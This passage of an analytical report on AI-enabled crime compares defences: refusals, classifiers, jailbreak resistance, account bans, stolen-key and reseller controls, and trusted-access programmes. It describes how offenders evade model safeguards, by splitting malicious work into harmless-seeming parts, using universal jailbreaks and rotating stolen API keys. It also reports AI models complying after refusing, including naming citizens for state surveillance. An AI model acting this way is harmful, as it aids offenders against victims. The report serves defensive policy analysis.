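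Like other records from AI providers, these figures leave out anyone who used another model or escaped detection, and Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. Four in five had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is unsurprising that so many were writing software. A request for malware is also comparatively easy to recognise, whereas an intruder can move between machines with standard administrative tools and never mention it to a chatbot. The 54 are therefore the accounts in which Anthropic saw lateral movement, and the real share among intruders who use AI could be higher or lower.

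In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments from Dread, a dark-web forum, for terms related to AI. They assigned nine of its communities to six stages of fraud. AI came up in 1.04 per cent of the content about building technical capability, but in only 0.05 per cent of the content about carrying out bank fraud and 0.04 per cent of the content about laundering the proceeds. Those last two stages had eight mentions between them. The forum data have different gaps from Anthropic's, since they include offenders whom no AI provider has caught, but they show a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's detection methods produced the pattern.

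The agreement has limits because Sundriyal and colleagues measured public discussion, and offenders may use tools they don't mention there. The capability stage consists of a single hacking community, whose members would presumably talk about new software anyway. None of the six stages covers conversation with a victim, for which workers in the scam compounds use ChatGPT every day, so an analyst who relied on the forum alone would not mark that scene.

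Neither source measures uplift. The count of 560 accounts that asked for help with malware does not show how many of their owners could have written, bought or downloaded it without that help. In its summary of the findings, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic argues that AI now performs work inside networks for people who lack the skill to do it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found little sign that AI was lowering the skill that newcomers need. If Anthropic is right, a lack of skill used to limit these offenders, and refusing to help them would restore that limit. If most of them could fall back on ready-made tools, refusals would mainly delay them.

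Marking a script scene by scene can miss the links between scenes, as one case in Anthropic's data shows. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts rated low-risk. It stood out because the operators had connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools, so that it could move from one stage to the next and choose what to do with little human help. AI had reduced the work of linking the scenes as well as the work within them. An analyst should therefore also mark who or what carries the results of one scene into the next, especially where that used to require a skilled person's attention.

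### Business email compromise

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as somebody the victim trusts at work, often a superior, and asks for an urgent payment. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network-equipment company Cisco, published a crime script for this fraud in August 2026. The script developed from an attempt to defraud a small community association. The treasurer received emails that appeared to come from the chair and asked for a bank transfer of a plausible sum. The reason given seemed vague and the tone slightly wrong, so the treasurer telephoned the chair, who knew nothing about the request.

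In the first four steps of Talos's script, the fraudster does research to find a target, a person to impersonate and a believable pretext. The fraudster then writes the message (step five), delivers it (step six) and tries to get the victim to pay (step seven). Laundering follows. The table applies the two questions to these scenes. The entries on whether the fraudster could manage without AI are inferences, because Talos did not ask that question.

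| Scene | What AI changes | Could the offender manage without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Research (steps 1–4) | Much cheaper | Yes for large firms; for small ones the work might not pay |
| Writing (step 5) | Cheaper, and possibly more convincing | Yes |
| Delivery (step 6) | Little | Yes, with email accounts or web domains |
| Payment by the victim (step 7) | Possibly more victims pay, if the message is better | Yes |
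| Laundering | Nothing reported | Yes, with mules or gift cards |

AI could change which crimes are worth committing by making research on targets cheaper. Suppose a fraudster spends $200 of labour researching each target and one target in 100 pays. Each success then costs $20,000 in research, so only organisations that can lose more than that are worth targeting. If AI cuts the research to $2 per target, each success costs $200, and a sports club's treasurer becomes a worthwhile target. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* shows that attackers waste effort on people who will never pay, and that the rarer viable victims are, the fewer of them an attacker can profitably pursue.

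The evidence that this shift has happened is thin. Talos inferred that AI was used because the target was small, but a person could have written those emails. Demands for bank transfers also do not look small. Fortra (2026), a security company whose researchers correspond with these fraudsters, found that wire transfer requests in August 2026 averaged $51,453 and that only a tenth were below $10,000. In nearly half of the frauds, the request was for gift cards instead, presumably in smaller amounts, so small victims may be more common than the transfer figures suggest.

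Loss figures don't show how much AI helps fraudsters either. IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025. According to PPC Land, about $30 million of this, or 1 per cent, came from complaints that mentioned AI. But the FBI counted AI only when the complainant mentioned it, and victims cannot see whether a fraudster used AI for research.

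Although AI helps most with the early steps, Talos rates delivery as the most effective point to disrupt. It recommends that email providers limit or block accounts that behave oddly or send unusually large volumes. A sending limit, like a bank's hold on a transfer, works whether a person or an AI wrote the message. It also covers tracks that separate later. Of the frauds Fortra recorded, 47 per cent asked for gift cards and 16 per cent for wire transfers, and a bank that holds suspicious transfers would do nothing about the gift cards. Most importantly, a fraudster who aims at many small victims has to send many messages, so a volume limit most restricts the strategy that easy research makes possible. Cisco Talos (2026), reviewing incidents from the second quarter of 2026, described intruders who sent more than 6,600 emails from one hijacked mailbox, which a limit would have cut short.

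Even so, delivery is not much of a bottleneck. Two-thirds of the frauds in Fortra's data came from free webmail addresses, which offenders can replace easily, and a patient offender can send a few messages from each of many accounts. The same Talos review describes a phishing campaign that used hijacked Microsoft 365 accounts and could bypass many email security gateways because the messages came from systems the recipients trusted. The attempt on the community association involved a couple of messages, far too few to trigger a volume limit.

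Talos also did not compare delivery with the scenes after it. Talos mentions in its post that fraudsters launder the money quickly, but the measures it proposes end with the victim, so its ranking leaves out banks and gift-card sellers. Cisco also has a commercial interest, since it sells Cisco Talos Email Threat Prevention, which detects this kind of fraud. The judgement may still be right, and email providers can impose sending limits without buying anything from Cisco. But the commercial interest is a reason to want figures, and Talos gives none that compare intervention points.

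Talos also proposes that defenders create fictitious organisations, which would do no real business but would have public profiles that an AI agent would find. Anyone who sends such an organisation a payment request is almost certainly a fraudster, so email providers could block that sender everywhere. A fraudster who has automated the research to save time is less likely to notice that the organisation is fake than one who does the research by hand.

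Volume limits therefore work well against fraudsters who send in bulk but poorly against those who send a few tailored messages. A check before payment looks better against the second group, and such a check saved the association. But the treasurer called only because the tone seemed wrong, and AI is likely to make such slips rarer. A rule to confirm every new payment request by calling a known number would not depend on anyone becoming suspicious, though honest colleagues would have to spend time on a short call for each request.

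## Refusals and classifiers: what they stop and what they cannot see

A refusal takes effect in the scene where the offender asks a model for help. In an invoice fraud, this happens before the email provider or the treasurer has anything to check. An analyst can judge a refusal by the same test as an email sending limit or a call to confirm a payment.

### What is visible from inside the exchange

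A model works from the text it receives: the user's request, the earlier conversation, any files, and standing instructions from the business whose app it runs in. A classifier usually receives some or all of the same text. The provider's staff can also check other sessions, linked accounts and network addresses, generally afterwards. None of them normally has direct information about the victim, the payment or what the user does with the answer.

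One of Anthropic's cases shows how little a single request can reveal. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotations, with the aim of obtaining European goods through third countries. Each of these tasks looked mundane. The evidence was elsewhere in the account, in briefings Claude helped write for the manager's director, which openly described the aim of evading European trade controls. In the dating-app case, by contrast, no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to personas they believed were human.

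### The case for refusals

Refusals work best when the output is itself the harm and few people could produce it unaided, as with sexual images of real people made without their consent. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, quotes a seller who in 2023 offered such images for $1 each, or 90 for $75. The price was low, but buyers still had to find a seller, and the seller needed a model that would make the images. In early 2026 the Grok image generator, built into the social network X, removed both obstacles. Its makers had promoted it as having very few restrictions on sexual content, and users produced so many sexualised and violent images of real people that critics called for a ban on the platform. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking sellers' prices as a rough measure of how well refusals work, since a model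 that is harder to misuse should push prices up.

A refusal can also remove the worst part of a crime without stopping the rest. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator asked for material naming real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, and the operator could have added names by hand, but apparently settled for the version without them.

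The forum study also contains the best evidence that refusals slow cybercrime more widely. It uses CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for terms related to AI and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the data to July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads. The findings therefore rest on a small part of the database, but the researchers selected threads in several ways. This mattered because the threads that an AI model picked out were mostly long discussions of AI-assisted coding, and on their own would have made such coding look far more common than it did in the random samples.

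Forum members' experience with unrestricted chatbots helps to explain why AI did so little for beginners. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots that they said had no restrictions and were often trained for crime. Members mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the tools might do, and those who tried them complained that only an expert could make the code work. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted that anyone could get the same results elsewhere. Ready-made scripts were more useful to beginners. Skilled members used ordinary chatbots for ordinary programming, which there is no reason to refuse. Many more members took up Claude for coding from January 2026, but again mainly for generic work, and newcomers still struggled to get useful results.

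The evidence about refusals consists largely of complaints from forum members. After late 2024, they had increasing trouble finding a working jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The jailbreaks they did find usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. Some members turned to open-weight models, which were slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals add enough friction and cost to prevent offenders from scaling up, though a determined offender can get past them. Many schemes on these forums earn only a few hundred dollars a week, so a modest extra cost could make them not worth running.

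Members' complaints show that refusals got in their way, but not how many crimes the refusals prevented. The study's two main findings are also in tension, because if unrestricted tools were of little use to beginners, refusals denied beginners little. Members did benefit from AI when they filled spam websites, ran social media bots or chatted with romance fraud targets, but the text they needed was mostly innocuous. The findings are consistent if the unrestricted tools were poor because they ran on weak models, while refusals kept offenders from making full use of strong ones. In that case, refusals will prevent less once strong models without restrictions are easy to get.

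### What the autonomous attacks change

Hughes and colleagues were confident that, up to mid-2026, there was no evidence of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. Their advice to policymakers was "don't panic". In September 2026 Anthropic published cases that look very different:

- An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers of a software company. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.
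- A lone French-speaking activist used AI agents against 42 political organisations, media outlets and their suppliers, and got inside at least 14.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown vulnerabilities in a month. The forum study had found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover new ones.

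These cases don't refute the study's description of forum members. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out state hackers and serious organised crime, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were unusual. Both accounts can be true if AI has helped most offenders a little and a few a great deal. But a few capable offenders can cause much of the harm, so a study of typical forum members is no reason to feel reassured about cybercrime as a whole. Its findings may also go out of date quickly. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months.

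The cases also show the limits of friction. An obstacle that deters somebody who earns a few hundred dollars a week will hardly deter the Russian-speaking offender in another of Anthropic's cases, who sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from one intrusion. Claude's refusals did not stop any of these offenders. Anthropic stopped them by finding and banning their accounts. The company says it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. Refusals and classifiers may explain the lack of detected misuse, but the general public cannot use Mythos, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

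### When the request fails and the tool gets built

Correct refusals do not always prevent a crime. One Iranian offender in Anthropic's report used free accounts to develop phishing pages and spyware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the work came in parts that each looked harmless, and the offender built spyware that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. A script analyst needs to know whether the offender obtained the facilitator, in this case the spyware, and the refusal rate does not measure that.

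In another case, two units linked to Iran's security agencies asked Claude to profile people and to write software. Claude refused the explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of the requests for surveillance tools. One unit built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users, as well as a tool for identifying who was behind a telephone number. Other operators then used such tools to profile Iranians. The safeguards were weaker in the tool-building scene, where a refusal would have prevented more harm. Refusing to build a tool could protect everyone the operators would use it on, while refusing to profile someone protects that person from one analysis.

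In Mali, an account ban came too late to stop a surveillance platform. A consultant there had used Claude to design it for the state intelligence service, and it covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic's ban ended the design work with Claude, but the platform, which runs on local machines with its own AI model, stayed in use. Much of the design work probably resembled any other large software project. But the consultant also had a warrant requirement removed from the component that writes dossiers on people, and a request like that gives a model a clear reason to refuse.

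Refusals can also vary from one conversation to the next. Anthropic investigated three linked surveillance operations by Chinese security bodies. In one operation, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing dissent, but later complied and named ten private citizens as targets for control. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

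Fraud can be harder still to recognise. The commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tried did not correctly flag any romance-baiting dialogues. But published cases, including Anthropic's, show how refusals fail while overstating how often they do, because an offender who gives up after a refusal leaves little for an investigator to write about, while one who gets through may become a case study.

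### How long safeguards hold under attack

Tests by specialists avoid this selection problem, because the testers record how much effort each model takes to break. Xander Davies leads a team at the AI Security Institute that attacks models to find weaknesses for developers to fix. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across the many requests that a harmful project would need. The table gives the approximate times Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* for three comparisons.

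| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, by type of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, likewise found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Part of the gap in the table arose because the team broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public. Davies attributes most of the improvement to the companies' deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers, because more capable models were only slightly more robust. Even so, his team had broken every model it tested.

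The difference between types of request matters most for choosing where to intervene. A company can truthfully report strong safeguards when it has protected one narrow category and left others almost open. Protection against hacking seems to have improved since. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026. That is similar to the earlier figure for biology, though the models and tests differed. None of these results is specific to fraud, and the innocuous messages that many frauds need would not require a jailbreak.

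Seven hours of a specialist's time is a much smaller obstacle to an extortion gang than to a hobbyist. Offenders can also share the cost, because a universal jailbreak works for everyone who learns of it until the provider fixes it. Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,000 to find and 100 offenders split the cost. If it lasts a week, each offender pays $10 for that week. If the provider fixes each jailbreak after a day and the next one costs as much to find, each offender pays $70 a week. Quick repair can therefore raise offenders' costs as much as stronger safeguards can. The forum members' complaints about jailbreaks that lasted only days suggest that providers were already raising costs this way to some extent.

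### Open-weight models

Developers cannot fix the safeguards in a copy of a model that an offender has already downloaded. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models when attackers can alter the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because they can then remove the safeguards altogether. Forum members whose posts Hughes and colleagues analysed had turned to sharing established jailbreaks for offline models. These jailbreaks keep working because the model doesn't change.

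At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading commercial ones. How much this gap matters depends on the scene. A fraudster who wants a polite reminder about an invoice does not need a leading model, so a refusal does little more than make them switch to another one. An intruder who wants an agent to work through a company's network unattended may find open-weight models less capable. For tasks that only the leading models can do, refusals delay offenders by roughly the length of the gap. The delay is useful if defenders act during it, for instance by finding and fixing the same vulnerabilities first.

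The gap may narrow as developers train models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to unauthorised distillation by Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes many open-weight models. The new model gains capabilities this way without Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from doing this, but that doesn't make the point about safeguards wrong.

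### Honest users and missing context

A stricter model also refuses more honest people. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a payment reminder comes from a fraudster, and a classifier stops 90 per cent of the fraudulent requests and 1 per cent of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 9,999 honest ones, or about 111 honest requests for every fraudulent one. The fraudsters it stops can still write the reminder by hand. The ratio improves if the crime requires something that few honest people ask for, or if the provider looks for suspicious patterns across an account before it acts.

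In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse belong mainly where offenders use the output. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. This would be true even of a model whose safeguards nobody could break. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A script analyst could easily reach the same recommendation by working through the scenes.

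Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. A model can't tell whether an adult consented to a sexual image, but they think refusing all nudes is acceptable, whereas refusing all emails is not. The model lacks context for both images and emails, so the decision depends on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would block, which varies from crime to crime. Anthropic faced the same trade-off in biology, where it found that a classifier alone could not both permit beneficial research and prevent harm.

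Narayanan and Kapoor also expected reviewing accounts afterwards to be easier than building safety into a model, since a reviewer can look at hundreds of requests together, and perhaps at the attack itself. They wrote at the time that there was no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked. Anthropic's cases now provide some. Its investigators recognised operations whose individual requests had looked innocent, but in Mali they were too late to stop the platform from going into use.

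Cullen replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor accept exceptions, the disagreement is largely about how many there are. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional safety engineers assess "downstream" safety, which concerns a system where people will use it, while researchers working on the most advanced AI models typically assess "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model could do regardless of the application.

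Cullen's side has a stronger case in 2026 than it had in 2024 because offenders now use models differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was a model that produces a piece of text and receives no further information. An agent that breaks into a network receives the victim's name, the stolen passwords and the files it copies, and an offender can't withhold all of this without giving up the automation. The model then has much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor argue it must lack. But it still can't tell whether the break-in is authorized. Companies hire specialists to test their networks by breaking into them, and a genuine test can look almost identical to a crime. A provider can tell which it is only by finding out who the customer is.

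## Controlling access to models: accounts, keys and resellers

A provider can check who its customers are when they sign up, when they pay and while they use the model. These access controls are based on the user or the pattern of use, whereas a refusal is based on a single request. The difference matters most when each request is harmless on its own. OpenAI, for example, disrupted a job-scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT mostly for translation. The scammers translated incoming messages into Chinese and their Chinese replies into English, Swahili, Haitian Creole or other languages. A model has no reason to refuse to translate a single sentence, but a provider can much more easily recognise a scam when an account's translations keep offering strangers high pay for liking social media posts.

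### Four routes to a model

Offenders get access to models by signing up normally, opening accounts under false identities, stealing someone else's access, or paying a reseller that relays their requests. Each route depends on different facilitators, so different controls apply to each.

| Route | What the offender needs | Controls that bear on it | Usual way round them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign-up | An email address, perhaps a phone number or card | Usage limits, review of the account's activity, bans | Open another account |
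| Fake accounts in bulk | Email addresses, phone numbers, cards and network addresses that look unrelated | Phone, payment and identity checks; linking related accounts | Buy each item from a specialist seller |
| Stolen access | A customer who exposes a key or has malware on a computer | Key security, spending limits, alerts for unusual use | Rotate among many stolen keys |
| Reseller relay | Money, and some trust in the reseller | Linking and banning the relay's accounts; identity checks on suspected resellers | Switch to another relay |

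Checks at sign-up don't stop people from using stolen access, because the real customer has already passed them. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer. Thieves also steal session tokens, which keep a person logged in. Okta, which sells login software, notes that a thief who reuses a stolen token needs no password.

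In one of Anthropic's cases, an affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group used a single stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. The French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political and media organisations ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys. The activist had written a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys, and rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with their owners' own. The usage was billed to the owners' accounts and appeared under their names.

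Thieves took these keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic, so the customers were best placed to prevent the theft. They could have kept keys out of published software and capped spending on each key. They also had a financial reason to do so, because a thief's use is charged to the customer, whereas the websites in the eWhoring script bore none of the cost of the fraud. Refusals have an advantage when keys are stolen, because a model can decline a request no matter who holds the key.

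### What a relay sells

Relays often charge far less than the provider, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports resale at as little as a tenth of the official price. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, explains that resellers keep prices low by abusing free trials, sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, and sometimes paying with stolen cards or reversing the payment afterwards. A provider can tighten its free trials, but only the company that runs a support chatbot can prevent this use of it.

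Some relays also cheat their customers. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, using questions that the real models usually answer correctly and cheaper ones often miss. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers measurably different from the official model's, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more (p = 0.07). One cheap relay's version of Opus got 70 per cent of the questions right, against 99 per cent for the official one. They could not tell whether a relay had substituted another model or altered the instructions. They also left out relays that accepted only cryptocurrency or had no English interface, which offenders may well prefer.

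A low relay price is therefore weak evidence that offenders can get a leading model cheaply. Some get a worse model, which gives them less uplift, and others become victims themselves. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold "Claude" access but sent the requests to a different model. The group also installed software that stole customers' real Anthropic logins, to sell to other relays.

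Relays are easy to replace. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services and found that 11 ran on the same family of free, open-source software. Four had closed before the paper was written. A new relay can use the same software but still needs working accounts or keys, which makes their supply a better target than the relay's website.

### Bans and the next pool of accounts

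A prepared customer can return quickly after a ban. In the largest ban in Anthropic's report, Anthropic removed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba had used to distil Claude. Alibaba had hidden the link between the accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. After the ban, it quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

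Few fraudsters could afford a spare pool of accounts that size, but they may not have to, because a relay can spread the cost of its accounts over many customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A smaller relay, for biology researchers, was running again within days of being banned.

Usage limits catch only some of this traffic. A daily limit might have stopped Alibaba's traffic, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day, and a limit low enough to block that would make the model useless to honest customers.

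The provider has to find what the accounts have in common. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues did this with Twitter accounts in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). With Twitter's permission, they spent ten months buying 121,027 fake accounts from 27 sellers. The sellers' registration software left traces, such as names built to the same pattern or a sign-up form completed within a second. The researchers used these traces to find several million more accounts, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95 per cent of all the accounts the sellers had registered.

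Immediately after the ban, 90 per cent of the accounts the researchers bought had already stopped working. Two weeks later the figure was 54 per cent. The ban had removed the sellers' existing accounts, but they could still create new ones. The researchers had warned that their method was suited to finding accounts that were already registered, because sellers who learned of it could change their software.

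Even a temporary ban can help if it comes early enough. The ShinyHunters affiliates sometimes needed only hours to get from first access to bulk data theft, so a provider that takes three weeks to notice a stolen key has missed many chances to interrupt them. A studio that runs dating personas for months is more vulnerable to bans, since each one interrupts conversations that are earning money.

### Price as a measure

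If a control works, an account that passes it should cost more on the underground market. A provider can therefore test a control by watching prices, without counting the offenders it has failed to detect. In the Twitter study, accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand and those without one cost $30, so a simple confirmation message raised the price by 56 per cent.

Suspending accounts can raise the cost of a working one without changing the advertised price. Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in the advertised price after the mass suspension, but at the median price of 4 cents, a buyer who received nine dead accounts out of ten was paying 40 cents for each one that worked. Two weeks later, the cost per working account was still about 9 cents, more than double the advertised price. Some sellers promised to replace dead accounts, and so bore part of the cost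 instead of the buyer. To learn the real price, someone has to buy accounts and test them.

A falling price can warn a provider that a control is failing. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) tracked the market for phone-verified Google accounts, which cost between $85 and $500 per thousand. Within months the price fell by 30 to 40 per cent, after sellers found a free service that gave a phone number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. They could use that number to claim five forwarding numbers and register five accounts with each, for a total of 25 accounts per CAPTCHA.

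Google blocked these numbers and allowed other internet-based numbers to verify only one account each. The price of accounts then returned to its earlier level. Sellers switched to other numbers, including some from internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before.

Newer prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to receive a verification code by text message for somebody else's account. It covers more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

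| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A provider that accepts numbers from many countries gets little benefit from those rules, because an offender can buy a number from the cheapest of those countries. WhatsApp is an exception because its users can see which country a number comes from. A fake WhatsApp account cost $1.02 on average, compared with 8 cents for one on Meta's platforms more generally.

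Prices also move with demand. In the month before national elections, WhatsApp verifications cost 15 per cent more on average and Telegram verifications 12 per cent more, probably because influence operations were buying local numbers. A provider that tightened its checks that month might have wrongly attributed the price rise to those checks. The reliability of the numbers also varies by seller. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's over 90 per cent.

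### When a higher price hurts

A rise in the price of accounts hurts an offender less when each account can reach more victims before the provider bans it. Suppose a fraudster earns an average of 15 cents per conversation after every cost except the account. The table shows the profit from one account.

| Conversations before a ban | Account costs $0.50 | Account costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $74.50 | $70.00 |
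| 20 | $2.50 | −$2.00 |

A tenfold rise in the account's price cuts the fraudster's profit by only 6 per cent if the account lasts for 500 conversations. If the provider bans it after 20, the same rise turns a profit into a loss. Each conversation earns the fraudster 15 cents before subtracting the account's price, so the account must last at least 4 conversations to cover the lower price and at least 34 to cover the higher one. Sign-up checks and early bans therefore strengthen each other, and a provider that invests in only one of them may see little effect.

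The calculation also explains why stolen keys are attractive. A thief who finds a key pays nothing to sign up, and the owner is billed for the usage, so only quick detection reduces the thief's profit. The price of an account hardly matters to an extortionist who hopes to make millions.

### Identity checks and their costs

An identity check that requires a government document and a live face should be harder to pass in bulk than text-message verification, because the offender needs a real person for each account. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would require both from some new customers. By September, Anthropic could also require proof of identity when its systems detected signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed to provide it. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest customers, but it also misses offenders who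 avoid suspicion.

Offenders can use other people's identities to pass identity checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a resale trade that may exploit people who provide their biometric data. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking offender set up fake verification sites that relayed everything to a real one. Victims completed a genuine identity check, and the offender kept their documents and the verified session. Stricter checks can therefore create new victims, whose names are then linked to crimes they didn't commit.

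Honest people bear much of the burden of identity checks. Some have no suitable documents, and others have good reasons not to hand over a face scan. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of 17,141 free disposable phone numbers, notes that people use such numbers to protect their privacy as well as to commit fraud, so a provider that rejects these numbers turns away both groups. Google faced a similar choice with the American carrier Bandwidth.com, which was the largest source of abusive accounts even though about 41 per cent of the registrations through it were legitimate.

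Excluding honest users by country can also strengthen the relays by giving them potential customers. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 unofficial services in the code of 187 research papers, most of them from places such as China, where providers do not sell access. These researchers were looking for a model they could reach and afford. Their payments help keep relays in business, and their ordinary requests help hide any offender who uses the same accounts. Providers restrict access by country for legal and security reasons, so they may not be free to let these customers in.

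Restrictions on new accounts can hinder small developers, because a new business's account looks much like a new fake one. To hinder distillation, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long exchange. A developer who has just signed up may have a legitimate reason to edit them, but has no track record to justify an exception.

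Wrongful bans are hard to count. Researchers estimated that Twitter's mass suspension made only about 58 mistakes per million accounts, but they based this on users who asked to have their accounts restored, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. A wrongful ban can also do more harm to a small company whose product runs on a model than to a social media user, who can open another account. The company may be unable to serve its customers while it waits for an answer.

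### Trusted users

Under a trusted-access programme, the provider restricts a sensitive capability by default and opens it to customers who show that they need it. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described such a system for hacking on Anthropic's most capable models. Classifiers block plainly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, while a Cyber Verification Program lets verified defenders continue with work that attackers also do. The provider uses what it knows about the customer to decide what it cannot tell from the request alone, for example whether a break-in is an authorised test.

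By September, Anthropic had concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, and said that other AI companies had taken similar steps. It wanted providers to consider a customer's institution as well as the account's history, and to keep enough data to detect misuse. Keeping that data would reduce privacy for customers who pay for a service that stores no record of their conversations.

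Verifying a person's identity does not establish what they intend to do. One offender linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the offender had also broken into and extorted. A security researcher might offer a record of such rewards as evidence when applying to join a programme. Programmes therefore need to keep monitoring people after admitting them. Independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them may still struggle to get in.

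Trusted accounts are also more attractive to thieves. The Russian-speaking offender who built the imitation verification sites attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model through one of them. Every attempt failed, but Anthropic reports that several groups now seek access to restricted models through suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Customers in these programmes therefore need better key security than ordinary customers.

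Restrictions on one model can also send people to another. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable but found its safeguards too obstructive, so it switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. A programme therefore works best when comparable models have similar restrictions, and it cannot restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It is also suitable only for capabilities that few honest people need, so it does little to prevent romance-baiting or invoice fraud.

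## Controlling tools, hosting and delivery to victims

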